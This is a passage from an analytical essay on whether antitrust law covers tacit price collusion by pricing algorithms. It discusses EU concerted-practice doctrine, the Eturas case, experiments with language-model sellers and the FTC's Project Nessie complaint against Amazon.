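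In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) disagrees with Harrington about existing law and argues that it already covers tacit collusion by algorithms. On this theory, tacit collusion by people is lawful only because no rule could prohibit it without producing errors. A judge can hardly order a manager to forget a competitor's prices, for example. Sethi argues that the assumptions behind this exemption do not hold for algorithms. A firm can indeed remove an input from a program or change how the program responds to it. But errors would remain possible, because an authority would still have to decide which responses to forbid.

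### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without necessarily reaching a full agreement. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that gaps remain where self-learning programs coordinate prices without human input, and firms may not realise that they have made this possible.

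The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm cannot avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control, much as an employee would. Holding a firm responsible for its algorithm's conduct does not establish that independently trained algorithms have entered into a concerted practice.

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered when travel agencies that shared a booking platform could be presumed to have colluded through it. The platform's Lithuanian operator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. If an agency did know, a national court could presume that it had taken part unless it had, for example, publicly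 distanced itself or reported the cap to the authorities. The software treated the agencies alike whether or not they had read the message, so testing it could not have shown which of them had gone along with the cap.

### Conduct or cognition?

Keppo and colleagues think authorities don't need to know how a pricing program reasons. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. Nobody can verify whether human executives coordinate through careful strategy or habits learned from experience, but authorities still enforce the law by "targeting conduct, not cognition".

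This argument is persuasive about the program, since the Atlantic City guests don't have to show that Rainmaker understood what a rival was or wanted anything. The argument is less accurate about the firms, because high parallel prices are not illegal by themselves under American law. Courts require an agreement, partly to avoid punishing competitors for acting independently.

Suppose two sellers in the three-price game use the matching rule and have always charged H. In one version, they started at H by chance. In another, their managers agreed by telephone to start there and to install the rule. Except for the telephone call, the two versions are the same, including the prices, the programs and the harm to customers. A rule based entirely on outcomes must therefore either punish the first pair, who never agreed to anything, or leave the second pair unpunished.

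The choice is easier if remedies and penalties have different requirements. The CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without having to establish that firms reached a common understanding. An authority with this power could require changes to a market where programs keep prices high, and fine only the firms it can show took part in an agreement or concerted practice. If it misread the market, it would still burden firms with an unnecessary remedy, but it would not have to accuse them of forming a cartel.

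An authority can also benefit from knowing which conditions raise prices, even if this doesn't reveal anyone's purpose. When Keppo and colleagues limited one of two patient language-model sellers' access to its rival's past prices, the margin over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%. They regard this as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. The support is indirect, because the sellers did not pool confidential information, and giving one seller less data is different from removing shared data from both. They also found that high prices did not last with five patient sellers, whose prices averaged only 3% above the competitive level.

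### Project Nessie and the evidence of company documents

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon shows how much a firm's documents can add. In a complaint filed in September 2023, the agency alleged that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict on which products other online shops would follow a price increase, raised its own prices on those products, and kept them high once the others had followed. The agency claims that this brought in more than a billion dollars. It filed the Project Nessie claim under the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, which does not require an agreement between firms.

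The three-price game shows why such a program could be profitable. If both sellers charge M and one moves to H alone, it loses 0.084 in that period. If its rival then follows, the first seller gains 0.033 a period, which makes up for the loss within three periods. Moving first is worthwhile if the seller can predict that its rival will follow, as a rival using the matching rule would.

Amazon said instead that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, that the program had not worked as intended, and that the company had dropped it years earlier. Both accounts of the program's purpose could fit the same rule, in which Amazon raises a price, waits to see whether others follow, and lowers it again if they don't.

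Documents can help distinguish the two accounts by showing how the developers measured Nessie's success. Measuring it by how often Nessie ended a downward spiral would support Amazon, while measuring it by the extra profit from increases that rivals followed would support the agency. The complaint cites an internal message from 2022 in which a senior executive raised the possibility of using Nessie again to increase profits. If the complaint describes it fairly, the message is evidence of what he hoped the program would do at that time, but weaker evidence of why others had built it years before.

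A firm's purpose can also change while its program stays the same. Suppose a manager installs a learning program in good faith, and six months later an analyst reports that prices have risen because the rival's program now follows every increase. If the manager keeps the program for that reason, she intends the high prices from then on, even though the pricing table hasn't changed. In the United States, her intention alone would not violate Section 1, because she hasn't made an agreement with her rival.
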